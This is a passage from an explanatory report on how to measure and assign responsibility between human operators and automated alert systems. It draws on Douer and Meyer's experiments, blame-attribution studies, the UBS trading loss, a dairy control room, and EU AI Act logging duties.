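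An organisation could isolate the aid's effect on working operators by introducing it to randomly chosen teams first and testing everyone unaided, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from general trends or changes in effort or cases.

Ability can also vary within a single shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes a study of planted threat images in which officers' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. An operator tested while fresh may therefore have had a lower d′ when the incident happened. People are also less likely to notice things that seldom appear, which is one reason airports plant threat images. The hit rate alone can't show whether they have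 become more cautious about raising an alarm or worse at detecting threats.

### The alert system's own error rates

The calculations also need the alert system's true and false positive rates. A vendor may have measured these on data unlike the cases the operator sees. Pedersen and colleagues note that growths can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up 13 percent of their sample, and that their system's training data may not have covered this difference.

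Good results in trials may not carry over to other settings. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. At her own hospital, the figures were 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without. The figures with AI measure the doctor and the system together, so they don't show whether the system detected less at her hospital or the doctors there used it differently.

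Suppose the system in the running example has a false positive rate of 14 percent at this bank, twice what the vendor measured. Its d′ is then about 1.6 instead of 2.0, and an alert means a 55 percent chance of fraud instead of 72 percent. An operator who trusts the vendor's figures will accept too many flagged cases as fraud. For the case in the example, the probability of fraud falls from 8 to 4 percent, so rejecting it was even more clearly the right choice.

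The bank can get some warning of such a change from the log, because the system now raises 251 alerts per 1,000 cases instead of 193. But alerts would rise by the same amount if the system worked as advertised and the share of frauds had grown from 20 to 29 percent. To tell the two explanations apart, the bank has to find out which flagged cases were frauds.

An alert system is easier to test than a person, because the bank can rerun the same version on stored cases as often as it likes. The stored cases must include some that neither the system nor the operator flagged, which the bank chose at random and investigated. Otherwise the bank will overlook the frauds that both missed and overestimate the system's true positive rate.

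## Do people contribute what the model predicts, and do they judge it rightly?

Even with correct figures for both detectors, the ResQu model can be wrong about real operators, who may trust an alert too much or too little. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with students' behaviour and asked the students how much they thought they had contributed.

### Sorting rectangles

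In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and the student decided whether to discard or keep it. Defective items were taller on average than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap so that half of the students had a d′ of 1.0 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. The rectangle appeared in a different place each time, so nobody could mark a cutoff by holding a finger to the screen.

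A small square above the rectangle was red if an alert system had classified the item as defective and green if it hadn't. Every student worked with two systems, a weak one with a d′ of 1.0 and a strong one with a d′ of 2.3. They did 100 trials with each, and only the last 50 counted. The students knew that the systems might differ in accuracy, but they had to learn how good each one was from the feedback after every decision.

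Out of every 50 items, 20 were defective. Students gained 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for discarding an intact item and lost 2 for keeping a defective one. These are the running example's payoffs divided by ten, so discarding an item is again the better choice whenever the probability that it is defective exceeds 40 percent. Each student received about 12 dollars, and a higher score improved their chance of winning another 29.

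| Student's d′ | Alert system's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best combined d′ | Combined d′ reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The measured share is the average human share calculated from the students' actual decisions. As the model predicts, it was lower with a better alert system and higher with a better student. It was within 13 points of the prediction in three of the four pairings, but almost four times as large as predicted when students who were weak detectors used the strong system.

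### A larger share and worse decisions

A student with a d′ of 1.0 should almost always follow the strong system. The best cutoffs after an alert and after silence are 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a rational student would go against the system on only about 1 item in 64. The students' cutoffs were only 2.0 apart. An operator with cutoffs that close together overrides the system on about 1 item in 10 and has a share of 47 percent, so this alone is enough to explain the measured 46 percent. (Calculating entropy from just 50 trials makes the measured share about two points too low, which is far too little to matter here.)

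The extra contribution made the results worse. These students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, but they would have reached 2.3 by copying every alert without looking at the rectangle. Copying earns 0.70 points per item on average, and a rational student would have earned about 0.01 more. A combined sensitivity of 2.0 earns at most 0.62.

Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. Earlier research found the same tendency, especially in people who performed poorly, but other explanations are possible. When the counted trials began, a student had seen only about 21 alerts from the strong system, so could have had only a rough idea of how often it was right. Douer and Meyer had also asked the students to compare the two systems for the factory, which may have encouraged them to keep checking the alerts against what they saw themselves.

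In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the first two pairings with 30 new students and got similar shares, 81 percent with the weak system and 49 percent with the strong one. They also reported how often the students discarded each kind of item, which is enough to calculate the average payoff.

| Points per item | Alert alone | Students with the alert | Rational operator with the alert |
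|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Strong system | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The students' added value was negative with both systems, at −0.04 and −0.16 points per item, so the factory would have done better without them even if their labor had cost nothing.

The same data suggest that the students were weaker detectors than the design assumed. The rates at which they discarded defective and intact items, calculated separately for items with and without an alert, imply an average d′ of about 0.7, not 1.0. Averaging over people with different cutoffs lowers this estimate, so the true figure was probably between the two. The overlap in height between defective and intact items sets only an upper limit on d′, and anyone who misjudges a height falls below it. With a d′ of 0.7, the predicted shares would drop from 69 and 12 percent to about 50 and 2 percent, so the students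 may have exceeded the rational share by even more than the published comparison indicates. None of the students sorted items without the alert system, which would have settled the question.

### A sensitive alert with an unsuitable cutoff

The second experiment tested the prediction that an operator should rely less on a system whose designer weighed errors differently from the operator. All 30 students had a d′ of 1.0, and both systems had a d′ of 2.3. One system used the cutoff that suited the students' payoffs. The other used a cutoff so low that it flagged 99.6 percent of defective items and 65 percent of intact ones. When this system gave an alert, the item had only a 51 percent chance of being defective. When it gave no alert, the item had a 99 percent chance of being intact.

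With the suitable cutoff, the predicted share was again 12 percent and the measured share was 43 percent, close to the 46 percent in the first experiment. With the low cutoff, the predicted share rose to 73 percent and the measured share to 85 percent. The students were right to rely much more on themselves with the low cutoff, even though that system was as sensitive as the other and far more sensitive than they were.

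But the students did not use the second system well. Their cutoff after an alert was close to the best one, but when it gave no alert they should have kept almost every item. That required a cutoff 4.6 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves, and theirs was only 0.6 above it. An inspector with that cutoff and a d′ of 1.0 discards about 14 percent of the intact items that the system has correctly cleared. The combined sensitivity was 1.0 when 1.4 was possible, so the students did no better with the system than a person with a d′ of 1.0 could do alone. A measured share close to the prediction is therefore not enough to show that people use an alert system rationally.

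### A correlation of 0.98

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares in the two experiments, and conclude that the model can predict real behaviour. The correlation was calculated from only six averages, each over 30 students, and two of the six come from the same pairing. It does not show how well the model predicts any individual student's share.

A correlation also measures only how close the points lie to a straight line, not whether the predictions equal the measurements. The line that best fits these six points is

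$$\text{measured share} = 37\% + 0.58 \times \text{predicted share}$$

On this line, a predicted share of zero corresponds to a measured share of 37 percent. The predictions were off by 17 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 where the predicted share was lowest. These cases matter most in the debate about keeping a person in the loop, because in them the model predicts that the person will contribute almost nothing.

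Much of the error disappears if we assume people move their cutoffs only halfway from the best unaided cutoff to the best aided ones.

| Student's d′ | Alert system | Predicted share, rational | Predicted share, halfway | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | d′ = 1.0 | 69% | 88% | 77% |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3 | 12% | 48% | 46% |
| 2.3 | d′ = 1.0 | 87% | 91% | 85% |
| 2.3 | d′ = 2.3 | 47% | 61% | 60% |
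| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, second experiment | 12% | 48% | 43% |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, low cutoff | 73% | 78% | 85% |

The average error falls from 17 points to 5. However, "halfway" was chosen to fit these results, on the assumption that the students had the intended d′. It would need testing on new pairings before anyone used it to predict an operator's share.

In the running example, moving only halfway raises the operator's average human share from 42 to 68 percent but lowers their added value. A high share can therefore result from using the alert too little.

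### From students to trained operators

The task met the model's assumptions better than almost any real job would. Errors in the alert and in the rectangle were independent, the proportion of defects stayed the same, and the students learned immediately whether each decision was right. Even so, the students' cutoffs were well short of the best ones. Bank analysts may never learn which of the transactions they let through were frauds, so it would be unwise to assume that they set the best cutoffs. An organisation can only know a trained operator's share by calculating it from that operator's decisions.

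It is much less clear that trained operators would err in the same direction. Douer and Meyer made defects common so that a short experiment would give stable error rates. They point out that when signals are rare, operators may become complacent and leave detection to the alert system, which would lower their share. The students also had nothing else to do, while a nurse with several patients has good reason to rely on the alarm for some of the monitoring. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake from the students, often following a model's help when it was wrong.

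Experience could also help in ways the experiments could not capture. A trained operator may have worked with the same system for years and know when it tends to fail. An analyst can also phone a customer for more information, while the students in the experiments had no way to learn more about the rectangles they saw. Nearly all the participants were undergraduates at one university, most of them in engineering, so the exact figures may not apply even to other students.

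### What people think they contributed

After working with each system, the students rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements were about their own contribution, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on their own detection abilities. Douer and Meyer reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number meant a larger contribution by the student.

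The average ratings largely followed the measured shares. In the first experiment, they were lowest (2.5) for weak detectors with the strong system and highest (4.9) for strong detectors with the weak system. Across the six averages from both experiments, the correlation with the measured share was 0.94. This evidence supports the claim that the students could tell where they had contributed more, but not Douer and Meyer's stronger conclusion that the students judged their contributions quite accurately. Nobody knows what percentage a given rating stands for, and Douer and Meyer rescaled both measures to compare them, which removes any general tendency to claim too much or too little credit.

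The ratings seem to have depended mostly on how good the students thought the system was. Douer and Meyer used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through other variables. In both experiments, the perceived quality of the system accounted for more of the effect on the ratings than the student's measured share did. This method can't firmly establish causation, particularly as the students rated the system and themselves in the same questionnaire.

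The students' impressions of the systems could also be wrong. In the second experiment, they rated the ability to tell defective items from intact ones at 5.9 for the system with the suitable cutoff and 3.6 for the one with the low cutoff, although both had a d′ of 2.3. The students apparently took the many false alarms as a sign that the system couldn't distinguish the items, when the problem was that the designer had set the cutoff too low.

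### What an observer sees

In their later experiment, Douer and Meyer had a second student sit behind each of the 30 who did the sorting, because managers and investigators judge decisions that someone else made. The observer could see the rectangle, the alert, the decision and the result. Both students then filled in the same questionnaire in separate parts of the laboratory.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
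|---|---|---|
| Measured share of the student who decided | 81% | 49% |
| That student's rating of their own contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The observer's rating of the same contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both the students who made the decisions and the observers recognised that the person contributed less with the strong system, but the observers saw a smaller difference. At the end, the decision-makers said they had relied much more on the strong system, averaging 6.2 on a scale where 4 meant no difference. The observers' average was 5.0.

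The two groups also explained the weak system's poor results differently. The experiment made the person and the weak system equally sensitive, but the students who made the decisions rated their own detection ability at 4.3 and the system's at about 3.7. Observers who saw the weak system first rated it at 5.0, slightly above their average rating of the person, while those who had already seen the strong system rated it at only 3.6. Observers with nothing to compare the system with were therefore more inclined to attribute the errors to the person.

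These differences are modest, and only 15 pairs saw the systems in each order. Douer and Meyer suspect that more distant observers have larger biases, as managers did in their 2019 study of a factory control room, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes*. They warn that an operator who rightly trusted a system may take the blame when it fails, becoming what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

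### Dividing responsibility between a person and an AI

Most people judge an incident without a model or error rates. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied what people rely on instead. They showed 50 people 16 animated car journeys, all of which ended with the driver, Jane, arriving late for work. Jane knows which roads are closed and her AI assistant knows where traffic is congested, but neither knows about accidents. Partway through, Jane decides which of them will drive the rest of the way. Participants rated how responsible Jane and the AI each were, from 0 to 100.

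The journeys came in pairs with identical routes, but a difference in traffic elsewhere determined whether Jane would have arrived on time if she had made the other choice. Under the but-for test, her responsibility should depend heavily on this. On average, it was only about 6 points higher when the other choice would have succeeded (95 percent interval −1 to 14).

Participants also held Jane more responsible when she chose poorly given what she knew, which is similar to what the reasonableness score measures. A model that combined how likely the other choice was to succeed with how much one would have expected her to make that choice had a correlation of 0.83 with her average ratings, compared with only 0.38 for the time she spent driving. For the AI, time spent driving was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a model based on what would have happened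 without its help.

These averages hide large differences between people. For 21 of the 50 participants, the time Jane spent driving was the best predictor of how responsible they thought she was, and the full model was best for only 3. Jurors or members of an inquiry may therefore disagree about an operator because they consider different counterfactuals, or because some of them consider none.

Participants held Jane more responsible than the AI overall. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a related tendency in four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a two-member bank lending team whose work had led to harm such as discrimination, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants assigned a human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI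 than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as that human member. They apparently did so because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

The tendency may depend on not knowing who made the mistake. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham told 628 people whether the human and the machine had each followed or violated a norm. Participants blamed whichever had violated it, and they blamed human and machine violators similarly. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, a trade-off that Chockler and Halpern's scores don't have.

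An operator with an alert system is more like someone who receives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an adviser and the person who decided, with 50 meaning equal shares. When the person followed advice to behave unselfishly, participants gave a human adviser 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0. They therefore held the person who decided mostly responsible, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human.

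People can also feel responsible for outcomes they could not have changed. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI either left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the drone's crash than the others did, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six.

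In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash, although participants didn't know this. Under the but-for test, no choice of action caused that crash, yet participants who had a choice felt more responsible for it than those with only one option. Earlier mistakes may explain part of the difference. The AI always left the correct action available, so the group with one option had fewer crashes in the first nine situations than the other groups.

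Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with a case very like the event in the running example. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's alert on a brain scan and missed a bleed. In one version, the radiologist examined the scan once, after the alert. In the other, the radiologist examined it both before and after the alert and found nothing either time. Nearly 75 percent judged that the radiologist in the first version had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the second.

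The second radiologist had taken more care, which is a legitimate reason to judge them more leniently. Their first reading also showed what they had concluded without the alert. If the operator in the running example had recorded a judgement of "noise" before seeing the alert, the evidence share and the reasonableness score would not change, but a jury would probably be less inclined to blame them.

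## How can an investigator use these measures after an incident?

An investigator normally starts with a file that contains the alert, the decision and the loss. The measures need several other inputs, and someone has to collect them. A workable order is:

1. *Fix the question.* Whether the job needs a person at all is a matter of added value. Whether to discipline the operator depends on how reasonable the choice was. Whether acting on the alert would have prevented the loss requires a structural model. The investigator should write down the question, along with the payoffs the organisation had communicated before the event.
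2. *Reconstruct what the operator saw.* This includes whether the alert reached this person, when it did, how the screen displayed it, and what else the operator looked at.
3. *Obtain the alert system's error rates and the base rate.* They should come from the operator's own workplace and from the software version and cutoff in use that day.
4. *Estimate the operator's unaided ability*, and find out whether the operator's evidence came from the same data as the alert.
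5. *Compute* the probability of a signal from the alert, from the operator's evidence and from both, then the expected payoffs, and then the measure that answers the question.
6. *Vary the uncertain inputs*, first one at a time and then together.
7. *Report ranges*, and state which assumption would overturn the finding if it were wrong.

The first five steps don't require knowing how the case ended, so an organisation could assign them to an analyst who hasn't been told. This would keep outcome bias out of the calculation.

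The sixth step is easy to get wrong. In the running example, the operator dismissed an alert after observing e = −1.5. Dismissing it was the better choice as long as the probability of a signal was below 40 percent. Suppose the investigator is unsure about four inputs.

| Input | Plausible range | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's unaided d′ | 1.07 to 1.93 | 2% to 22% |
| Base rate | 15% to 25% | 6% to 10% |
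| Alert system's false positive rate | 7% to 14% | 4% to 8% |
| Correlation between the two detectors' errors | 0 to 0.5 | 8% to 18% |
| All four together | | 1% to 59% |

None of the four can change the verdict alone, but two of them can together. If the operator's d′ was 1.07 and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability of a signal was 52 percent, and rejecting lowered the expected payoff by 6. With that correlation, the verdict holds only if the operator's d′ is above about 1.2, rather than 0.72. So the investigator's time is best spent finding out where the operator's evidence came from before refining the estimate of the base rate.

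The evidence share also varies from 62 to 89 percent across the range for d′ alone, so reporting it as "79 percent" suggests more precision than the data support.

### When nobody recorded what the operator saw

Most logs would not include the observation of −1.5, and without it the investigator can't calculate the evidence share or the reasonableness score. If the investigator assumes that the operator followed the rule, they can conclude only that e was below −0.15, so the evidence share could be anywhere between 44 and 100 percent. That assumption also makes the reasonableness score 1, when the investigator wanted to find out whether the operator had followed the rule.

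The investigator has partial substitutes. Computer records may show which screens the operator opened, for how long, and whether they phoned anyone. The investigator can also give the case to the operator's colleagues who don't know how it ended. If the operator was merely unlucky, only about 5 percent of them should reject it, so if six out of ten do, the case itself must have looked innocent. The operator's own account is worth having, but the operator now knows the outcome and may be facing dismissal.

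Most of this would have been settled if the log had included the operator's estimate of the probability of a signal, entered before seeing the alert. Suppose the operator had entered "about 1 percent". With a base rate of 20 percent, the operator's evidence would have divided the odds by about 25. The alert multiplied them by 10, so the combined probability would have been about 9 percent, close to the true figure of 8. The investigator would not need the operator's d′ if the operator's stated probabilities were usually about right, which the investigator could check against past entries.

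When the operator only looks at a case because of the alert, the next best record is the operator's reason for dismissing the alert and their level of confidence, entered at the time of dismissal and before anyone knows the result. The log should also contain the system's score, cutoff and version, and the time the alert appeared on a named person's screen. The organisation also needs to take a random sample of dismissed alerts, including those that never caused trouble, and check whether the alerts were correct.

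### The dismissals an inquiry never sees

In 10,000 cases, the example's system raises 1,934 alerts. An operator who follows the rule without a lapse dismisses about 310 of them, of which about 241 are false and 69 are true. Nobody opens an inquiry into a correctly dismissed false alert, so investigators see only the 69 cases in which the operator overruled a correct alert.

Compare a careless operator who dismisses the same number of alerts at random, without looking at the cases.

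| Per 10,000 cases | Follows the rule | Dismisses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 310 | 310 |
| Dismissed correctly | 241 | 87 |
| Dismissed wrongly | 69 | 223 |
| Wrong, as a share of all dismissals | 22% | 72% |
| Wrong, as a share of the dismissals an inquiry sees | 100% | 100% |

A single dismissed true alert is weak evidence of whether an operator is careful or careless. The careful operator dismisses 5 percent of true alerts and the careless one 16 percent, so one such dismissal multiplies the odds of carelessness by about 3. An investigator who thought beforehand that one operator in ten was careless should now put the chance at about 26 percent. A random sample of 20 dismissed alerts is much more informative, because about 4 of them would be true for the careful operator and about 14 for the careless one.

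The 69 cases are also a small part of the harm. This careful operator misses 522 signals in 10,000 cases, and the system gave no warning for 453 of those signals. Those misses are less likely to lead to a disciplinary hearing, because nobody ignored a warning.

### The UBS loss

Douer and Meyer propose applying their measures to the 2011 loss at UBS. They suggest computing the employees' contribution from the anti-fraud system's error rates and the employees' unaided ability to detect fraud, then using the employees' payoffs to judge whether it was reasonable to ignore the alert. Two regulators have published findings detailed enough to show how much of this analysis an investigator could complete.

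Kweku Adoboli, a trader on UBS's exchange-traded funds desk in London, lost 2.3 billion dollars and hid the positions behind fictitious trades. Computer Weekly's *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti* quotes a memo acknowledging that the bank's systems had detected unauthorised or unexplained activity and that staff had not sufficiently investigated it. Douer and Meyer ask whether it was right for the chief executive and the co-heads of equities to resign over this. But White and Bosley's *UBS equities heads quit as bank admits mistakes* reports that the chief executive had quit over the losses before the memo appeared.

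The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), from the British regulator of the time, lists the warnings.

| 2011 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 15 July | The desk exceeded its risk limits four times | Once, the supervisor congratulated the desk on its profit and said it needed permission; twice, nobody took specific action |
| Mid-July to August | A reconciliation showed a futures trade with no counterparty | A junior employee accepted the trader's explanation |
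| 8 August | Futures trades had been booked late | The supervisor said the trader would correct it that day and did not ask how it had happened |
| August | The trader asked for 1.6 billion dollars of profits and losses to be set aside as errors | A junior controller did not adequately challenge the requests |
| 19 to 24 August | A discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs reached senior staff | A risk committee concluded that no money was at risk |

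Even defining the question is hard in the UBS case, because there was no single operator. Supervisors, the operations staff who processed trades and the controllers who checked profits each saw some of the warnings. The summary by the Swiss regulator FINMA, *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), criticises these groups for never combining what they knew.

Reconstructing which alerts each person saw can also change an investigator's count of ignored alerts. UBS had an automated portal that sent supervisors reports of cancelled, amended and late trades. After a reorganisation in April 2011, the desk's new supervisor was in New York, but the report on its fund trades still went to the previous supervisor in London. FINMA found that the London supervisor acknowledged such warnings although he was no longer responsible for the desk. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, and after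 that only the desk's own traders received it. An investigator would be wrong to count these as alerts that the New York supervisor ignored, since they never reached him.

The staff's own evidence was also unusual because much of it came from the suspect. To use invented figures, if an honest trader can explain a discrepancy 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 80 percent of the time, hearing an explanation lowers the odds of fraud by only 16 percent. FINMA also says the explanations were implausible.

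No one can calculate an average human share, an evidence share or a reasonableness score from the public record, because it lacks nearly every number these measures require. The FSA mentions a high number of alerts but does not report how many were false. Neither regulator gives the share of desks with unauthorised trading, how well staff could detect it unaided, or what payoffs staff faced. The findings also concern only one desk, whose trader turned out to be a criminal, so they don't cover the discrepancies on other desks that had innocent explanations.

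An investigator could still estimate how likely trouble had to be to justify a further inquiry, because that threshold depends only on costs. One of the limit breaches involved a position of more than 200 million dollars, on which a 5 percent fall would lose 10 million. If a proper inquiry cost 100,000 dollars and would have prevented such a loss, it was worth making whenever the chance of trouble exceeded 1 percent. Using the eventual loss of 2.3 billion dollars in this calculation would be hindsight. For most of the warnings in the table, particularly the later ones, the chance of trouble was above 1 percent. This supports the regulators' main criticism, that staff accepted explanations without investigating, but it does not show how much any one staff member contributed to the loss.

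### A dairy control room

The only published application to a real workplace had better data. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. An operator who flushes that container ruins the milk, and usually finds out about five minutes later, when green product comes down the line.

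Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, so true alerts vastly outnumber false ones. The probability that an alert is correct is 0.99975, so about one in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that 90 percent of the time they could tell for themselves whether a container was empty, mainly by remembering when they had last filled it. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Inspecting one that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels, because it delays production by 15 minutes.

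Even an operator who believes the container is full should comply with the alert, because the probability that it is full is still only 0.2 percent. Flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for inspecting. Inspecting would be justified only if the operator's evidence were about 580 times as likely for a full container as for an empty one. For a judgement that is right 90 percent of the time, that ratio is only 9. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, so the operator's actions are entirely predictable from the alerts and the average human share is zero.

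Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was, from 0 to 100 percent. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels of milk. Of the five, the control-room operator assigned little responsibility and the shift supervisor assigned full responsibility. The finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. In the second, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the container had been filled some hours earlier, and the three managers assigned only partial responsibility. In the third, the operator doubted a true alert and went to check. Most of the five approved of this, although on average it is by far the more expensive choice.

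Douer and colleagues rightly call these answers anecdotal, since there was only one respondent per job. The managers may also have been thinking of duty. In that sense, someone whose job is to choose the right response is "responsible" for a wrong one.

The share of zero has its own limits, because it describes an ideal operator and was not calculated from a log of what the operators actually did. It is also an average, which the study contrasts with judgements of particular events. In the 10,000-shekel incident, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the alert. A container normally lasts four hours, so anyone who knew this had far stronger evidence than a 90 percent guess. But the supervisor was elsewhere, and as far as the description shows, the operator did not know.

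The supervisor complained that the operator should have called to ask. If a minute's delay costs 50 shekels, about the same as an inspection, calling about every alert would cost 50 shekels per alert and save about 1. A call would be worthwhile only if the operator had a specific reason for doubt. Displaying the time of the last filling next to each alert would provide that reason at almost no cost. It would also give the operator something useful to contribute, which would raise their share above zero.

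### Hindsight and the conditions behind a decision

People who investigate software failures often distrust this kind of counterfactual reasoning. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals*, an engineering blog post, argues that statements such as "they should have paid attention to the alerts" comfort people after an incident and stop them from asking why nobody did. If an email alert needs no action 90 percent of the time, a team learns to ignore it. The post recommends asking why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

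This is a good objection to the but-for test used alone, because that test takes the outcome as known and can end the inquiry at the last person who could have acted. It is a weaker objection to the measures for single events, because the reasonableness score is one way to assess whether the action made sense at the time, using figures like the 90 percent in the example. The post also goes too far when it claims that counterfactuals are useful only to someone with a time machine, because anyone who recommends a change after an incident believes that the change would make similar events go differently.

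The objection is partly right, because the calculation takes the alert system and the organisation as given. It can show that dismissing an alert was sensible because most alerts were false, but not why the organisation put up with such alerts for years. An investigator can ask the same "what if" questions about those conditions, such as what would have happened at UBS if the portal had sent its reports to New York.

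Porter and colleagues note that a guide from NHS England tells patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. They argue that investigators can't understand how an injury came about without talking about causes, and that the remedy is to keep causation and blame separate.

### Low shares, high shares and blame

A low human share does not necessarily excuse an operator. An operator who approves every alert without looking has an average human share of zero, the same as the ideal operator in the dairy. If the job included a duty to examine each case, that zero is a sign of neglect.

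The model can help distinguish the two situations because it predicts what a competent operator's share should be. The predicted share is zero in the dairy and 42 percent in the running example. A measured share near zero in the running example would therefore be a reason to check whether the operator was looking at the cases at all. It would not prove that the operator wasn't looking, since an operator may also defer to the system out of misplaced trust or because a supervisor punishes overrides.

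High shares carry the opposite danger, that the operator, as the person nearest to the failure, can take the blame and so protect the manufacturer and the employer. Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues describe the same risk when an organisation keeps a human in the loop so that someone is accountable, but that person has little knowledge of the system or control over it.

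Douer and Meyer hope that their measures will protect such operators by showing how little they contributed. That works in the dairy but fails where the system is bad. If an employer lets the example's alert system deteriorate until its alerts carry no information, the operator's average share rises to 100 percent. The operator also catches only 54 percent of signals instead of 74 percent, and so misses 40 more signals in every 1,000 cases. An inquiry that looked only at the share would hold the operator fully responsible for losses that the employer's neglect had made more common. Investigators therefore need to report the share alongside the best result that anyone could have achieved with that system.

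### What a court has to decide

Courts already use rules for some of these questions, and each of the measures resembles one of them.

| Legal question | Nearest measure | Result in the running example | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the harm have happened but for the act? | Structural causal model | No, if accepting always prevents the loss | A court must also be satisfied that the model is right |
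| Is it more likely than not that the act caused the harm? | Probability of necessity | 100%, on the same condition | It describes a class of similar cases |
| Did the operator take reasonable care? | Reasonableness score | 1 | The law sets the standard, and payoffs set the score |
| How should the parties divide the damages? | None; the evidence share looks similar | 79% | It measures information, and fault plays no part in it |

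A percentage could do the most harm in the last row, because a judge who heard that the operator's share was 79 percent might take it as a proposal for dividing the damages. But comparative responsibility, also known as comparative negligence, applies to people who breached a duty. If the operator took reasonable care, there may be no negligence to divide, however much of the evidence was theirs. The operator's share for the same event is also only 59 percent when measured by the weight of evidence, and Douer and Meyer warn that experts who use different statistical methods can reach different conclusions and confuse a court.

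An expert could avoid expressing the operator's contribution as a percentage. The expert could say instead that, given what the operator knew, the chance of fraud was about 8 percent, or between 2 and 22 percent allowing for uncertainty about the operator's ability, and that acting was worthwhile above 40 percent. This conclusion depends on the operator's evidence being independent of the system's.

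Douer and Meyer explain that in a civil case over an operator's failure to check, the claimant has to show only that the failure more probably than not caused the harm, and the court then treats causation as certain and awards full damages. If the probability is 50 percent or lower, the claimant receives nothing. In the bank's trial of automatic blocking described earlier, the probability of necessity was between 44 and 56 percent, so the data could not settle whether a case met the standard.

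Suppose instead that an operator never examines the cases the system does not flag, despite a duty to do so. In 10,000 cases the system misses 610 frauds, and an operator who looked would have caught 158 (26 percent) of them. Every victim can prove the breach, but none can show that looking would probably have prevented their own loss. Under the all-or-nothing rule, none of them recovers anything from this operator, although the neglect certainly caused about 158 losses. A rule that awarded damages in proportion to the probability would give each victim about a quarter of their loss.

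### The law in December 2026

European law will soon require some of the records that an investigator needs. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to keep any system-generated logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system performs, and report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities.

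These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Even then, the Act might not cover the bank in the running example, because the Act's entry on credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

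A log that complies with the EU AI Act may not contain what the operator saw. The duty to keep logs covers what the AI system generates automatically, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no particular fields. An organisation could therefore keep a complete record of its alerts without recording why its staff dismissed them.

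Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The FSA found that concealment at UBS went back to December 2008, almost three years before the bank discovered it. Financial institutions instead keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

The duty to assign oversight may prove more useful to investigators. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart will not be enough to prove compliance. It says an organisation should hold evidence including who the named reviewer is, their authority to decide, what should prompt them to intervene, and how they escalate a problem. Such a record would have exposed the gap between London and New York at UBS.

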